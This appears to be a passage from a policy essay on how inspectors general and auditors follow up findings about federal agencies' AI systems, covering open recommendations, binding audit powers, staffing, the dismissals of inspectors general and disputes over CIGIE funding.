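On balance, auditors can establish some facts that courts can't, but only when they measure results. Courts should defer to those measurements, not to the fact that an audit took place. If independent investigators find that 12% of the heating model's flags were right in January, a judge should normally accept that figure. Whether 12% is enough to justify holding heating money is a legal question that the judge must still decide, even if an auditor has approved the file.

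### What happens after a report is published

Most findings never reach a judge, so faults are usually corrected through recommendations. The agency first says whether it agrees, partly agrees or disagrees, normally in a letter printed with the report, and often gives a target date. An agency has six months to decide what to do about an inspector general's audit, and a 1994 federal law gives it 12 months from the report to finish the action it chose. If it misses that 12-month deadline, the inspector general must list the unfinished action in every semiannual report to Congress until it is complete.

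In January 2026, eight months after TIGTA published its audit of the IRS selection models, the audit's three recommendations were still open on Oversight.gov, the inspectors general's shared website. The IRS wasn't late at that point, but two of the recommendations were waiting partly on Treasury guidance. In July, the IRS research unit still had no Treasury guidance on OMB's rules. If that is the guidance the IRS meant, those two recommendations had probably passed the 12-month mark unfinished.

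The public can learn little from the entry except that the recommendations are open. It shows six open recommendations because it lists each of the three twice. It gives no target date and doesn't explain why the recommendation on combining algorithms was open when the IRS said it had already done that. It also lists $0 at stake for all three. Taxpayers wrongly selected by a model for examination lose time and worry about the outcome, but the site's two money columns (questioned costs and funds for better use) don't count those harms, so anyone who ranks recommendations by dollars will find these three at the bottom.

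Other AI recommendations are at earlier stages. VA has set itself a target date of April 2027 to act on its inspectors' three recommendations. USDA's September 30, 2026 date for assessing its high-impact AI uses has just passed, so a follow-up reviewer can now ask for the assessments. The IRS's date for completing its missing impact assessments is November.

Agencies usually send documents when they ask to close a recommendation. The documents often show that the agency has a written policy, which may be all the recommendation required.

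| Recommendation | What the agency might send | Better evidence that it fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| IRS: set up a plan to measure its selection models | The plan | Results for two periods, compared with the older selection method and with a target set beforehand |
| IRS: finish impact assessments | Signed forms | Forms that match how staff handled a sample of recent cases |
| USDA: assess which uses are high-impact | A list with a label for each use | Written reasons for the eight uses the inspectors picked, and proof that USDA stopped or waived any that fell short |
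| SBA: improve how it identifies high-impact uses | A new procedure | The answer the procedure gives for the fraud pilot, with reasons |

Auditors can make it easier to get faults corrected by writing recommendations that an agency can close only by showing a result. For example, an agency could close "Develop a testing process" by writing a memo, but it would have to report the share of flags that were right or change its practice to close "Test the model on a random sample of this year's claims, and stop holding payments on a flag alone unless at least half of the flags are right."

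A closed recommendation hasn't necessarily been implemented. GAO, for example, uses the status "closed, not implemented" for recommendations that an agency didn't carry out and that GAO no longer expects it to. A reader who counts closed recommendations as corrected faults will overestimate how much has changed.

If an agency agrees to correct a fault and then does nothing, the inspector general can raise the matter with the agency head, brief congressional committees or audit the system again. For particularly serious or flagrant problems, the Inspector General Act provides a stronger option called a seven-day letter. The inspector general reports the problem to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days, with any comments. Congress can then hold hearings or cut funding, but it doesn't have to act.

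Agency counsel should treat an open recommendation as a warning of future lawsuits. Suppose the inspector general reports in June that most of the model's flags are wrong, and in September the agency denies Walter's claim because of a flag. Walter can argue that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, which is much easier to show when its own inspector general had already described the problem in writing. This is one of the few ways a technical finding can gain legal force without a new law.

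### Where auditors can give orders

Some countries let their auditors do more than recommend. When Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the national government, finds something illegal, Article 71 of the Constitution allows it to set a deadline for the agency to comply with the law. If the agency doesn't comply, the court can suspend the act and tell Congress, but Congress has the first chance to suspend contracts. The court can also fine officials.

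The Court of Accounts can set deadlines and suspend acts only where it finds illegality. It also reports on whether programmes perform well, but there it usually makes recommendations. The auditors could order a Brazilian agency to stop averaging people's annual income where the law required a fortnightly figure, but if the agency's model were wrong 88% of the time, they could probably only recommend changes, unless some rule made that error rate unlawful. Binding powers alone would therefore do little for the heating claimants, but they would help much more if the agency had adopted a rule setting a maximum error rate.

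Binding powers also have drawbacks. An auditor who wrongly suspends a fraud control may let improper payments through for months. Agencies that fear an order may also tell auditors less, and inspectors general depend heavily on staff who are willing to explain what went wrong.

### Technical staff

Caputo acknowledges that GAO and the inspectors general would need more technical capacity and money to audit AI as the proposal requires. Large offices can hire their own data scientists, and small ones could share specialists through CIGIE, but CIGIE's budget for this is small. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* requested $22.5 million, most of it from charges on the 72 member offices and from training fees. The request included $1 million for a data analytics center, or about $14,000 per member office.

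A good test needs investigators as well as data scientists. In the benefit-fraud example, an auditor measuring both false flags and missed frauds had to examine about 200 flagged and 2,340 unflagged claims. At two hours a claim, that would take one investigator nearly two and a half years, while an analyst could draw the sample and calculate the results in a few weeks. Inspectors general already employ investigators, but those who know the benefit rules may be harder to spare than a statistician. The audited agencies have staff shortages too, as the unfilled responsible AI posts at the Pentagon show.

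### Dismissals and the courts

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The Inspector General Act requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, including those from VA, USDA and SBA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

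On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate eight inspectors general whom President Trump had fired. CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump* reported that she wrote that the president had broken the law. But she found that they had not suffered the kind of harm that justifies reinstatement, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. She postponed their other claims until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

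That ruling, issued on June 29, 2026, struck down the protections that had stopped presidents from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. It doesn't obviously decide the inspectors general's case, because Congress never limited a president's grounds for removing them and required only notice and reasons. The case restarted in July, when Reyes set August dates for both sides to prepare motions for judgment. The officials have also asked for back pay. Even if they win, the notice rule looks like weak protection, because a president who ignores it may owe some money but can keep the replacement.

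Three of the eight offices (VA, USDA and SBA) still published unfavourable findings about their agencies' AI in 2026. Cheryl Mason, whom Trump had nominated after dismissing her predecessor, led VA's office by then. This is good evidence that new leadership hasn't stopped inspectors general from reporting poor AI controls. It is weaker evidence that they are independent in general, because missing paperwork is fairly safe to criticise and outsiders can't see which reviews an office decided not to start.

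Dismissals could also reach lower-ranking staff. CBS News reported that in March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, accepted the Justice Department's argument that Congress can't restrict the president's power to remove a class of officials called inferior officers. The full Federal Circuit, an appeals court, agreed to hear the case of two dismissed immigration judges. Their lawyer says the government's argument could extend to every civil servant. If it did, an analyst who recorded that most of a favoured model's flags were wrong would have less protection from dismissal than today.

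### Money and control of the inspectors general's council

In September 2025 OMB told CIGIE that it would not release the council's money for the coming fiscal year. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* quotes an OMB spokesperson saying inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan". Two senior House Democrats, Garcia and Raskin (2025), wrote to OMB in October that it was withholding at least $28 million and that Oversight.gov and the websites of dozens of inspectors general had gone offline. Two Republican senators, Collins and Grassley, also asked OMB to reverse the decision.

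OMB later released nearly $4.3 million to keep the council running until January 30, 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). The episode matters for follow-up because some offices rely on the shared site, Oversight.gov, to show what agencies haven't done. The web page for TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), a November 2024 inspection of AI governance at the IRS, links to Oversight.gov for recommendations that remain open, and that link didn't work while the site was down.

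A House bill, Comer's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, would go further by abolishing CIGIE and having OMB run Oversight.gov, write the standards for inspections and mediate disputes between inspectors general. The House Oversight Committee has voted to advance it, according to *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) by American Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the bill. In June the House also passed an anti-fraud bill that many Democrats opposed, partly because they feared political influence on inspectors general, according to Newhouse's (2026) *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*.

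Supporters of abolishing the council have a serious complaint based on a GAO report, which found that the council often missed requirements when it investigated alleged misconduct by inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). Investigations routinely took longer than the 150 days the law allows, and some final reports did not accurately reflect the investigators' conclusions (House Oversight Committee, *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*).

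Those failures are a good reason to change who investigates inspectors general, but they have little to do with who should write inspection standards, the part of the bill that would most affect reviews of AI. Audits would still follow GAO's Yellow Book, but inspections, such as the one of VA's chat tools, would follow standards from OMB. OMB also wrote the rules on high-impact AI and has told agencies to adopt AI faster, so it would set the standards for checks on its own policy. The same conflict would arise if Congress put Caputo's central audit office inside OMB and told courts to defer to its audits.
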